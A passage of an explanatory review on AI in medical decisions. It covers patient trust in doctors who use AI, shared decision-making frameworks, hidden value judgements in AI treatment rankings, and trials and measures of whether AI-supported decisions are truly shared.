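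If an AI wrongly gave a low-risk result to 100 people with melanoma, and they behaved as the participants said they would, 34 would still see a GP within a week. If a dermatologist approved all 100 results without noticing an error, only 28 would, leaving these patients worse off than with AI alone. If the dermatologist corrected half of the results, about 61 would (47 with corrected results and 14 without). On these figures, a dermatologist has to catch only about 9 errors in 100 for supervision to do these patients more good than harm.

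### When the doctor uses AI

During a consultation, patients can judge a doctor's use of AI only by what they see or hear. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four eye appointments. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images. It fell to 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

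The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output:

| | Alongside the images | After the doctor's own assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI highlights features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Trust without AI was 5.17, so participants objected mainly to a doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis before forming an opinion. Many wrote that they feared doctors would rely too much on the AI, and some asked that the doctor commit to a diagnosis first.

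That fear is reasonable, but the order in which a doctor works is a poor guide to whether the doctor catches errors. In the experiments by Xu and Everett, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Schaffernak's participants could judge only by the order, because the stories left out what the AI had found and whether the doctor agreed.

Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less than their trust, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between groups. Every story ended with a worrying finding, so even people who distrusted the process may have thought it safer to accept treatment. A story in which the doctor says nothing is wrong would better test whether distrust changes behaviour. The participants were also about 25 on average, much younger than most patients with two of the four eye problems described.

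### Taking AI answers to an appointment

Patients who consult AI on their own often plan to check its advice with a doctor. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* (Chai, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 110 men whose prostate cancer was under regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment. None would accept an AI's recommendation of treatment without further checking. The response rate was only about 5.5%, so these men may be more engaged than most.

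Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, studied what happens when such patients see a doctor. They interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed another 546. Interviewees typically turned to AI when a symptom was worrying but not clearly urgent, or when it appeared at night. They used the answers to choose a hospital department, prepare questions and understand a doctor's brief explanation.

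One interviewee had a painful flare-up of gum disease and learned from AI that irrigation, or rinsing out the infected area, might help. The dentist recommended pulling the tooth but agreed to try irrigation when the patient asked. Learning about this option from AI helped the patient take part in choosing the treatment.

Many interviewees hid the AI's role because they worried that the doctor would feel distrusted. Hiding it weakens the doctor's check, because a doctor who knows that a chatbot suggested a diagnosis can ask what the patient typed and left out. Patients may also start describing their symptoms in the chatbot's terms, and the doctor may then agree with the chatbot partly because of how the patient described them. Interviewees said that they trusted the doctor more when the doctor agreed with the chatbot.

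Patients could lose trust in a doctor who disagreed with an AI. An AI told one patient that her radiating pain might be shingles, but the first doctor she saw found no rash and recommended a breast examination. She lost trust in that doctor after a second one confirmed that shingles could cause such pain. The first doctor's decision to rule out a breast problem may still have been sensible, since no rash was visible.

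In the survey, people who rated AI's answers more highly also reported taking a more active part in consultations (a correlation of 0.61) and trusting doctors more (0.49). All these ratings came from the same questionnaire, so the pattern could arise simply because some people tend to give high ratings. People could also have used AI for one illness and had the appointment for another.

### What people say and what they do

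People imagining an illness may be more likely to follow AI advice than people who have one. In Swain's experiment, over 90% said they would see a GP within a week of a high-risk result. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker made by Infermedica, the company where they work. Of the users advised to go to an emergency room, only 23.7% of those using the chatbot and 10.5% of those using the questionnaire said they intended to go.

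The illnesses and the advice differed from those in Swain's study, and some users may have had good reasons to stay at home. The gap between the chatbot and the questionnaire is also hard to interpret, because users chose which one to use, and only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the question about their plans. Although the symptoms were real, the answers still describe only what users intended to do.

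Studies of skin apps allow a rare comparison between what patients say they would do and what app users actually do. Swain and colleagues describe a study of patients who had seen a GP about a harmless lesion that an app rated low-risk, in which 54% said the rating would have reassured them enough to cancel the visit. But in insurance records from another Dutch study, claims for harmless lesions were three to four times as common among people who used the app, and twice as common even after a low-risk result. App users may have been more worried to begin with, so the app did not necessarily cause the extra visits, but the records show no sign of the cancellations that the patients' answers suggested.

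A randomized trial can observe behaviour without this problem. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Some patients described their illness to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. The chatbot users had already spent 3.5 minutes with it, so only the doctor saved time. They also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, although they knew which group they were in. The main outcomes did not include whether patients got the right treatment.

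Few studies of triage tools follow people after they receive advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of older rule-based tools. Three compared the tool's advice with a nurse's or doctor's judgement, and one compared it with the care patients used over the next 48 hours. Later care is a flawed standard, because a correct warning looks unnecessary if the patient ignores it.

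*More than Decision Support* (2026) used diaries to follow patients as they sought care, asking them for each day's chatbot transcripts and an account of what the doctor said. Researchers could link such transcripts to medical records to see what a patient left out of the chat, whether the advice was right, and whether the patient acted on it.

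## How can AI be fitted into shared decision-making?

Accurate AI advice can still lead a patient and clinician to the wrong treatment, because the best choice depends partly on what the patient cares about. Shared decision-making (SDM) makes the patient's priorities a definite part of the consultation. AI can help with parts of that process, but it can also settle questions the patient was supposed to answer.

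### What makes a decision shared

*Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1997) sets out four conditions for sharing decisions about life-threatening illnesses that have several possible treatments with uncertain outcomes. At least the physician and the patient take part, both share information, both work towards agreement on a treatment, and they agree on the one to use. The revised model in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999) adds that the approach can change partway through the encounter, for example when a patient who first asked the doctor to decide starts to want a say.

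The fourth condition, agreement, is now in doubt. *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians* (2025), written by 25 people from 13 countries, tells clinicians that agreement is welcome but need not be the goal. The second condition, that doctor and patient share information, applies directly to AI. If an AI's estimate shapes what the doctor proposes and the patient never hears about it, that condition is not met.

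Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, turned the idea into three kinds of conversation:

- *Team talk*: the clinician explains that there is a choice, offers support in making it and asks about the patient's goals.
- *Option talk*: they compare the options, including the harms and benefits of each.
- *Decision talk*: the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, and they reach a decision that reflects it.

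The conversation can move back and forth between these and continue over several visits. The team developed the model by consulting 19 experts, then surveying 153 people with an interest in the subject and 316 doctors, 59% of whom thought it could help in practice. Only 7 of the 153 described themselves as patients, so the model has more support from professionals than from patients.

In this model, a patient has a first reaction to the options, then forms an informed preference by comparing them. An AI that asks for preferences before the comparison records only the first reaction.

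### What AI can add or distort at each step

Before the visit, a patient can use AI to learn that there is a decision to make and to find questions to ask. If the AI names a treatment first, the patient may arrive thinking the decision has already been made. Di Palma and colleagues suggest that the clinician ask what the patient typed, read the whole answer, and find out what the patient found convincing or worrying. The patient's reaction is useful to know even when the chatbot was wrong. For example, a patient who liked its suggestion of a shorter treatment may be worried about missing work.

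During option talk, nobody can choose an option that the software left out. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) say that surgical patients should see delayed treatment or no treatment among the options whenever these are reasonable. Spitzer's team suspected that radiologists who saw five named diagnoses assumed the list was complete, and patients could make the same assumption about a long list of treatments.

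Each option also needs numbers. Koliou and colleagues want a validated prediction model to supply them and an LLM only to explain them, because an LLM can produce a plausible probability that no data support. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a prediction model's score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean an 82% chance. A score is usable as a probability only if it has a defined outcome, a time period, a reference group, and evidence that predicted risks match observed rates.

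The same numbers can also sound very different depending on how an AI presents them. *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) describes a hypothetical 82-year-old stroke patient. Removing the clot might raise the chance of living independently from 25% to 50%, with a 10% risk of bleeding in the brain. An AI could truthfully say that the procedure doubles the chance of independence, that 25 more patients in 100 end up independent, or that half of patients don't regain independence even with it. A patient who hears only the first version will probably be the most willing to have the procedure.

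Simplifying a document can make it easier to read but may weaken its description of risks. In one study that Koliou and colleagues review, GPT-4 lowered the typical reading level of consent forms from 15 academic medical centres from US grade 13.9 to grade 8.9, or roughly from university to early secondary school. In a Korean study of liver surgery, an LLM also made the text more readable, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than those in the original. Both studies examined documents, so neither shows whether patients understood more.

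In decision talk, AI can prompt patients to say which outcomes matter to them and summarize their answers. Koliou and colleagues warn against inferring patients' values from demographic data. If software treats an 80-year-old as preferring comfort to a longer life, it biases the discussion before the patient has said what they want.

AI can then draft the record. A note that gives the reasons for a choice helps the next clinician reconsider that choice if circumstances change. But a fluent note can describe a discussion that barely took place. Di Palma and colleagues do not accept documentation alone as evidence that a patient took part. They want the record to state what the AI contributed and which of the patient's priorities affected the plan.

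According to Koliou and colleagues, the strongest evidence is for conventional digital tools rather than AI. In one review, 11 of 13 interactive tools improved patients' understanding. In another, covering 58 trials and 14,981 people considering planned surgery, decision support improved knowledge and preparedness. An AI tool therefore has to improve on a good decision aid, which is harder than improving on an unaided conversation.

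### Why a prediction is not a recommendation

A prediction says what is likely to happen. A recommendation also says which outcome is better, and that requires a judgement of value.

Suppose treatment has shrunk two patients' rectal cancers until doctors can no longer find them. Each patient can have surgery anyway, or choose close monitoring and have surgery only if the cancer returns. An AI gives both patients the same predictions, which are invented here:

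| Within five years | Surgery now | Close monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer returns | 10% | 25% |
| Lasting bowel problems | 60% | 20% |

Count the return of the cancer as 100 points of harm and lasting bowel problems as *b* points. If the harms simply add up, the expected harm is:

surgery = 0.10 × 100 + 0.60 × *b* = 10 + 0.6*b*

monitoring = 0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × *b* = 25 + 0.2*b*

The first patient is a retired teacher whose brother died of cancer. The teacher would find bowel problems a nuisance, so *b* = 20. Surgery then scores 22 points and monitoring 29, and surgery is better because the lower score is better. The second patient drives a bus and can't leave the wheel to find a toilet, so *b* = 60. Surgery then scores 46 and monitoring 37, so monitoring is better. Both patients have understood the numbers and chosen well, since surgery is the better option only when *b* is below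 37.5.

An AI that ranked the options by the chance of cancer returning would put surgery first for both patients. That recommendation would be wrong for the driver, even though every prediction would be correct. An experiment that scored surgery as the right answer would count the driver's refusal as under-reliance on the AI.

The clinician still has to check the AI's predictions, because a bad one can mislead patients even when their values are well understood. If the AI wrongly put the chance of the cancer returning under monitoring at 50%, monitoring would score 62 points for the driver, who would then choose surgery.

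### Whose values does the AI use?

The best-known argument on this point concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended (green), worth considering (amber) and not recommended (red). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the cancer. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) objected that the ranking applied this priority to every patient and concealed that it was a value judgement. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid gruelling treatment got the same list as one who would not. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with the computer taking the doctor's old role, and called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals.

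One reply is that Watson only advised. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) distinguish supporting a decision from making it, and note that in theory the authority to decide stayed with the clinician and patient. They concede that the line is blurred, because a system that produces a ranked list has already worked out an answer. McDougall, responding to Di Nucci in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), denies that the argument was a prophecy of doom and says that such systems bring both risks and opportunities.

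The dispute depends on whether people can set a ranking aside once they have seen it. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment moved towards the AI's number even though they were free to ignore it, which supports McDougall's position. But they were not weighing a patient's wishes, so this is only indirect evidence.

Agreement between Watson and oncologists could not resolve the matter either, because it compares one set of professional preferences with another and leaves out the patient's. Di Nucci and colleagues describe a study in Thailand in which local oncologists' choice matched one of Watson's green or amber options in 83% of cases. Some of the disagreement arose because the oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States.

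Diagnosis also involves values, because software needs a threshold for recommending further tests. A patient who considers a missed disease *k* times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up should want follow-up when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). If the AI estimates a 5% risk of cancer, a patient with a *k* of 50 should have a biopsy, because their threshold is about 2%. A patient with a *k* of 10 should not, because their threshold is about 9%.

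Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives the example of software that recommends follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds 80%. By the same formula, that threshold implies that a missed disease is only a quarter as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. Few patients would agree, but the doctor sees only the recommendation, not the probability. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher quoted by HAI, says designers must allow for patients who want above all to stay out of hospital as well as those who fear a missed disease.

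With LLMs, nobody may have chosen a threshold. Harvard DBMI's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports Isaac Kohane's argument that models learn whose perspective to put first from the human feedback used in training, and that this could be the perspective of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers.

One of the two main remedies is to keep patients' values out of the software. A bioethics professor interviewed by DataEthics.eu wants Watson to give purely medical advice and people to make the decision. This is simple, but software that gives no ranking still reflects a choice about which outcomes to report. If it gave the bus driver the risk of the cancer returning but left out bowel problems, it would still steer the driver towards surgery.

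The second remedy, proposed by McDougall, is to let the patient's values change the ranking. Software could show the driver that the better option changes when *b* passes 37.5. But people often guess how bad an unfamiliar condition would be, and their answers can depend on how they are asked. Some have no firm view, so the software still needs a default. It seems safer to show the outcomes side by side first, and to offer a ranking only if the patient wants one after talking about what matters to them.

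### What three frameworks tell a clinician to do

| Framework | Where it comes from | What the clinician does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i-SDM (2024) | A study with six cancer-care professionals | Helps developers work out what a future tool should do |
| AI-SDM (2025) | A conceptual paper with an invented stroke case | Supplies the findings, corrects the AI's explanation and confirms the decision |
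| Relational framework (2026) | A synthesis of 21 sources | Works through five sets of questions about the AI and the decision |

*The i-SDM Framework* (Hao, Löeckenhoff and colleagues, 2024) laid the groundwork for an application to help cancer patients who miss out on shared decision-making because of low health literacy or poor access to care. The study involved professionals, so it leaves open whether those patients would want one.

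AI-SDM organizes the consultation around the AI in four phases. First, the clinician enters an assessment, and the patient or family states goals and attitudes to risk. Next, the AI combines predictions with guidelines and writes one explanation for the clinician and another for the patient. The clinician and the patient or family then question the AI, which revises its explanation while the clinician checks and edits it. Finally, they decide, and the AI drafts the record.

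In the stroke example, this would happen while the patient, who already had mild cognitive impairment, was losing brain tissue. As'ad and colleagues do propose shorter summaries for emergencies. They also suggest that the framework would suit slower decisions, which seem a better place to begin, such as whether an older person with kidney failure should start dialysis.

Di Palma and colleagues build their relational framework around the conversation instead. Its five domains each give the clinician something to do:

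- *Role and influence*: explain what the AI did, whether it changed the proposal, and which of its limitations matters in this case.
- *Verification and contestability*: check the AI's inputs, evidence and omissions, and make it possible to challenge the result.
- *Preferences*: ask which outcomes matter most and which burdens the patient would find hardest to accept.
- *Uncertainty and revisability*: say what remains unknown, when to reconsider the decision, and which changes should prompt an earlier review.
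- *Accountability and continuity*: use an authorized system, report unsafe behaviour, and leave a record from which others can reconstruct the decision.

The frameworks differ most when the evidence conflicts. If a predicted risk contradicts a guideline, AI-SDM gives more weight to validated risk factors and flags whatever remains unresolved. Somebody has to choose those weights in advance, so McDougall's worry about hidden judgements applies here too. Under the relational framework, the clinician should treat disagreement with the AI as a reason to investigate and, if the stakes are high enough, to get a second opinion.

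AI-SDM also lets the clinician and patient ask the AI to justify its answers. However, Di Palma and colleagues tested ten LLMs on written cases and found that asking "Are you sure?" without adding any information lowered overall accuracy, because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. Questioning an AI therefore doesn't replace checking its answer against something else.

The relational framework has not been shown to work. One author did all the coding and built the framework, the team chose sources to cover the topic instead of searching exhaustively, and nobody has tested the framework in clinical care. It may also take too long to use, since a consultation as short as those in the Chinese chatbot trial would leave under a minute for each domain even if the doctor did nothing else.

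### What patients want from a three-way consultation

For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues interviewed 36 kidney transplant patients at a German centre, 21 of them together with a relative or other support person. The centre was studying an AI that estimates the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days.

For final treatment decisions, 30 of the 36 participants trusted their doctor more than the AI, 6 had mixed views and none trusted the AI more. But 22 wanted the AI to be part of shared decisions. Many imagined a consultation with three parties: the patient and support person together, the doctor, and the AI, which would contribute information but have no vote. One man wanted to look at the screen during the appointment, so "that both the doctor and I see the same thing". A woman said she would want someone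 to ask whether she had understood, but "I don't think I will be asked that."

The patients were interviewed by telephone at the start of the study, so they described hopes and fears more than experience. Twenty-six of them had received their transplant over ten years earlier, and people who have depended on specialists for that long may trust doctors more than other patients do. Some patients pictured a program that works in the background, while others pictured one that talks to them, and the second kind caused more unease.

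### Telling patients what the AI did

In the same interviews, 31 patients felt they knew too little about the AI, and 31 wanted to know more about how it reached its recommendations. Sassi and colleagues propose a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine. It would state the AI's purpose, data and limits, how well it works for particular groups, and who is accountable for the final decision.

Patients need to know what an AI tool did in their own case, as well as the general description a leaflet gives. Telling them about every piece of software would make that information hard to find, so Di Palma and colleagues say a clinician should explain the AI's part if its output was a reason to choose, exclude or prioritize an option, or to decide how urgently the patient needed care or follow-up. This would include a risk estimate that changed the proposed treatment, but not a spelling checker.

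This rule goes further than a general legal notice, but it relies on clinicians knowing when an AI has influenced them, and those in the Beijing knee study apparently did not. A clinician who writes down a provisional plan before opening the AI's output can compare it with the final plan and give the patient a more reliable answer about the AI's influence.

Disclosure may also make patients less comfortable. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomized British study in which people read about a consent conversation. When the conversation was supported by AI, 87.6% judged the consent valid but only 59.5% were satisfied. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, satisfaction was above 93%. This shows that the AI's involvement matters to patients, which is a reason to tell them about it, though some clinicians might draw the opposite conclusion.

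### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients are too ill to take part in a conversation. Sassi and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other surrogates made about 75% of decisions for hospital patients with life-threatening illnesses. Preference prediction would use AI to estimate what the patient would have chosen, based on the choices of similar people or on the patient's own records and messages.

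When a patient cannot make a decision, a frightened relative has to guess what the patient would want, often within hours, and may confuse the patient's wishes with their own. Some patients have no relative to ask. An AI prediction of the patient's wishes could give the surrogate or doctor some evidence and ease the burden of deciding.

The evidence so far is limited. Di Palma and colleagues describe a review of 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts patients' values. The technical results were promising, but few teams had tested their systems in real care. Many of the systems served clinicians or health services, and few helped patients work out their own priorities. The ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, warns that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as a person's expressed wish. For example, a remark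 to a friend about never wanting to be kept alive by a machine may mean something different years later.

Average accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 80 of 100 unconscious patients would refuse a ventilator and 20 would want one. A crude model predicts refusal for everyone, while relatives use what they know about each person:

| | Right | Ventilated against their wishes | Denied a ventilator they wanted |
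| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relatives | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Model | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The model is right more often, but it is wrong about every patient with a minority view. Its errors are also harder to undo, because a patient wrongly denied ventilation may die, while doctors can usually stop ventilation that was wrongly started. If wrongly denying a ventilator is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly using one, the relatives do better overall. A model with more personal data would make fewer such errors, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

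When a patient can still answer, Di Palma and colleagues would use a predicted preference only to prompt a question. When the patient can't, the law, any advance directive and the rules for surrogates still apply. Within those limits, a doctor could tell a daughter that most people in her mother's position refuse a ventilator, and ask whether she has any reason to think her mother would choose differently. That would combine the model's prediction for similar patients with what the daughter knows about her mother, though she might give the prediction too much weight. Researchers could check the predictions against what patients who recover say they would have wanted, but surviving may change their answers.

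## How can a study show that a decision made with AI was shared?

An accurate prediction does not show that a patient took part in a decision. In the rectal cancer example, a surgeon could read the AI's correct figures and book the bus driver for surgery without asking what the driver does for a living. A study that scored only the AI's accuracy would count this as a success. Asking patients whether they were satisfied might also miss the problem, because a patient can be pleased with a kind, competent doctor who made the choice alone.

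Researchers have more direct measures, which differ in who fills them in:

| Measure | Who fills it in | What it covers | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPTION-5 | Trained observers, from a recording | The clinician's effort on five tasks, such as pointing out that options exist and asking for preferences | What the patient understood |
| CollaboRATE | Patient | Effort to explain the problem, to listen to what matters most, and to use it in choosing the next step | Options that nobody mentioned |
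| SDM-Q-9 | Patient (doctors have a matching version) | Nine statements, such as "My doctor and I selected a treatment option together" | Options that nobody mentioned |
| Decisional Conflict Scale | Patient | How unsure the patient feels about the choice | Whether feeling sure is justified |
| Decision quality | Patient, sometimes with treatment records | Whether the choice was informed and matches the patient's stated preferences | Who made the choice |

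### The same consultation can score 19 or 73

Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, recorded 98 consultations with 20 Dutch trainee GPs. On scales from 0 to 100, observers using OPTION-5 gave the consultations an average of 19, the trainees gave themselves 57, and the patients gave them 73. Patients' and observers' scores were only weakly correlated (0.21). *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, a 2025 study of women with urinary incontinence, found an even weaker link. When observers' OPTION-5 scores were ten points higher, patients' scores on the SDM-Q-9 questionnaire were only 0.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

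Patients can't rate a doctor lower for leaving out an option they have never heard of. Baghus and colleagues suggest that some patients did not realize their preferences mattered to the decision, because the trainees rarely raised the subject. An AI could make this worse by removing an option before the consultation starts, since both doctor and patient may then sincerely report that they considered every option.

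Observers can also miss what the patient contributes, because every item on OPTION-5 concerns what the clinician does. If a patient uses a good decision aid to compare the options the night before the consultation, the clinician can earn credit for supporting that preparation but has less to explain. The score could therefore fall even though the patient is better informed.

*The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE* (Barr, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) tested CollaboRATE by showing each of 1,341 US adults one of six animated consultations about a slipped disc, scripted to contain known amounts of sharing. Viewers gave an average of 86 out of 100 when the doctor explained the problem thoroughly, asked for the patient's preferences and used them, but still gave 46 when the doctor did none of these. Scores also rose with viewers' opinion of the doctor's technical skill (a correlation of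 0.42), so an impressive AI report could raise the score by making the doctor look competent. In *Translation and Psychometric Evaluation in Cancer Care of the German Version*, CollaboRATE was about as closely correlated with satisfaction with care (0.46) as with SDM-Q-9 (0.47).

The Decisional Conflict Scale has a different weakness. A patient who reads a confident but false prediction may feel very sure and so get an excellent score. Testing decision quality guards against this if researchers check what the patient knows against the correct figures. But a doctor can also match the choice to the patient's wishes by guessing them correctly, so a study needs evidence about the conversation as well as the choice.

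### An AI decision aid for knee replacement

People with severe knee osteoarthritis can have the joint replaced or manage the condition with exercise, painkillers and injections. The better choice depends partly on how they weigh pain relief against the risks of surgery. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested an AI tool with such patients at a clinic in Austin, Texas.

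Both groups worked through the same educational material. The AI group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how committed they were to recovery, and how much surgical risk they would accept. They then received a personal report with a machine-learning model's estimates of the benefits and complications of surgery. The surgeon got the same report and went through it with the patient. The team randomized 145 patients and analysed 129, 69 with the full tool and 60 with education only.

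Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, repeated the comparison with 201 patients and a longer list of outcomes:

| Outcome | 2021: full tool | 2021: education | 2025: full tool | 2025: education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision process score (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Below the top CollaboRATE score | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
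| Knee function at last follow-up (0–100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Got the treatment they had chosen | 84% | 73% | 91% | 76% |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

In the 2021 paper, the difference in the process score was 20.0 points (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 26.1), a very large effect of more than one standard deviation. In the AI group, 14% of patients gave less than full marks for satisfaction, compared with 33% in the control group, and knee function improved by 4.9 points more (0.8 to 9.0). The differences in surgery, consultation length and whether patients got their chosen treatment could be due to chance. The paper's figures for getting the chosen treatment, 76% and 64%, are percentages of everyone randomized instead of everyone analysed.

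The process score comes from patients' answers to questions such as how much they and the surgeon discussed the reasons for and against each treatment. The surgeons knew which patients had the full tool, and the protocol required them to discuss a report on those subjects with that group alone. A higher score therefore partly shows that the surgeons followed the protocol. Getting surgeons to have that conversation is a benefit, but a paper handout might have prompted it too.

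The 2025 trial found a smaller difference in the process score, 13.0 points (5.2 to 20.3), or about half a standard deviation. Patients with the full tool also reported less decisional conflict (1.0 compared with 3.3, both near the bottom of the scale) and less regret after six to nine months (18.2 compared with 27.2 out of 100). But CollaboRATE scores no longer differed significantly between the groups, and average satisfaction was 9.7 out of 10 with the full tool and 9.5 without it. Jayakumar and colleagues argue that the process score measures sharing more directly than CollaboRATE does. That may be right, given how many patients give CollaboRATE full marks, but in 2021 CollaboRATE scores were clearly better with the tool.

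The result for knee function is hard to take at face value. The groups differed by about 3 points at three months and 22 points at six to nine months. Extra operations can't explain the later difference, because about 10 more patients in 100 had surgery in the AI group, and each of them would have had to gain over 200 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that the tool made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment. However, patients rated their own knees and knew which group they were in, and an effect this large from one clinic visit needs to be replicated elsewhere. Jayakumar helped develop the tool, and the university has a royalty agreement with OM1, the company behind it.

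Both papers call the process score "decision quality", but neither trial tested whether the full tool left patients better informed. Their measure of concordance compares the treatment patients chose with the one they received, so a patient who chose surgery because of a wrong prediction and then had it would count as concordant.

### Was it the AI?

Neither trial shows whether the predictions made the difference, because patients in the AI group also did the preference exercise and their surgeons saw the results. Thinking about what they wanted may have helped these patients more than the percentages did. To find out, researchers would need a third group that received the education, the exercise and a report to the surgeon, but no predictions. Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014) piloted a similar package in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*.

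*Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the prediction. It compared an online predictive tool with usual care in 211 participants and found no significant change in their willingness to have surgery after six months. But a good prediction should make some patients more willing and others less willing, so the average could stay the same even if the tool helped both groups. Measuring willingness also doesn't show who made the decision.

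In the Jayakumar trials, the same surgeons saw both groups, so habits they learned from the reports could carry over and hide some of the tool's benefit. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, avoided this by randomizing surgeons at two Danish departments to use a decision aid or provide usual care.

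Most studies of newer AI tools have not yet measured decisions. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026), rheumatologists rated an LLM's output for ten cases of childhood arthritis, giving it an average of 2.3 out of 3 for safety but only 1.7 for factual consistency. The team also asked patients how valuable the aid seemed. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (2026), Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients about a prototype that compared antidepressants for a fictional patient. Such studies can improve a tool's design, but nobody in them used the tool to make a treatment decision.

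For the systematic review *AI and shared decision-making*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) screened 927 papers published up to June 2025. Only 6 of the papers they included were experimental studies, compared with 30 conceptual papers, 20 observational studies (mostly of attitudes), 18 reviews and 6 plans for future studies. The abstract gives the number of included studies as 66, but the results section gives 78, which fits the percentages. Giorgetti and colleagues also excluded 70 studies of AI predictions and 30 of patient education because these contained too little about shared decisions. Many researchers are therefore building tools that could inform a shared decision, but very few have tested whether the decision is then shared.

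### Scoring recordings automatically

Observer ratings are slow and expensive, which is one reason large trials rely on questionnaires. In *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations*, Ponce-Ponte, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the ratings using 157 filmed consultations about blood thinners for atrial fibrillation. Their method is based on a theory that people who understand each other start to talk alike.

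The team first trained language models to pick the next sentence of a consultation from ten candidates. The best one, a version of the older model BERT, was right 64% of the time, and a smaller model trained from scratch was right 23% of the time. The team then divided each consultation into ten parts and used the models to estimate how predictable the doctor's and the patient's sentences were in each part. From these estimates, they calculated an "alignment score" in four ways to summarize how the gap in predictability between the two speakers changed during the conversation.

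To validate the scores, the researchers compared them with two measures they already had for every consultation: observers' ratings on OPTION-12, the longer forerunner of OPTION-5, and the patient's Decisional Conflict score. With four scores from each of two models, there were 16 possible associations, and the researchers found three. Two of the smaller model's scores rose with OPTION-12, and one of BERT's scores rose as decisional conflict fell, so no score was related to both measures.

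This is weak support. The team accepted a false discovery rate of 20%, so about one in five of its positive findings could be false. Judging by the published *p*-values, none of the three would have passed at a stricter 5%. Oddly, BERT followed the conversations much better than the smaller model, but its scores were unrelated to the observers' ratings. Another problem is that a patient who merely echoes the doctor may sound well aligned.

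Other teams have used AI to identify specific behaviours. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, used 21 recordings of surgeons and families discussing spinal surgery for a child. Trained coders marked where 12 behaviours occurred, such as explaining risks or discussing preferences. Agreement between two human coders was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM given only written instructions scored 0.14, and a small model trained on the coders' labels scored 0.23. On patients' preferences and values, arguably the most important category, they scored 0.10 and 0.12 respectively. The LLM was a modest one that could run on the hospital's own computers to protect privacy, so a current leading model might do much better.

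AI did far better in *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (2026), where its OPTION-12 scores for 61 training conversations agreed closely with a human rater's (0.86 on a similar scale). Its task was easier because it gave each conversation an overall rating, and because a simulated patient is unlikely to interrupt or bring parents into the conversation.

### A trial that separates facts from preferences

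A factorial trial could vary both the accuracy of the AI's prediction and whether the AI's ranking fits the patient's priorities. It would use simulated consultations about the rectal cancer case, with volunteers and practising clinicians, to avoid misleading real patients.

Every volunteer would first complete the same education and preference exercise. The trial would enrol those who, like the bus driver, mind lasting bowel problems enough for close monitoring to suit them better than surgery. Researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups:

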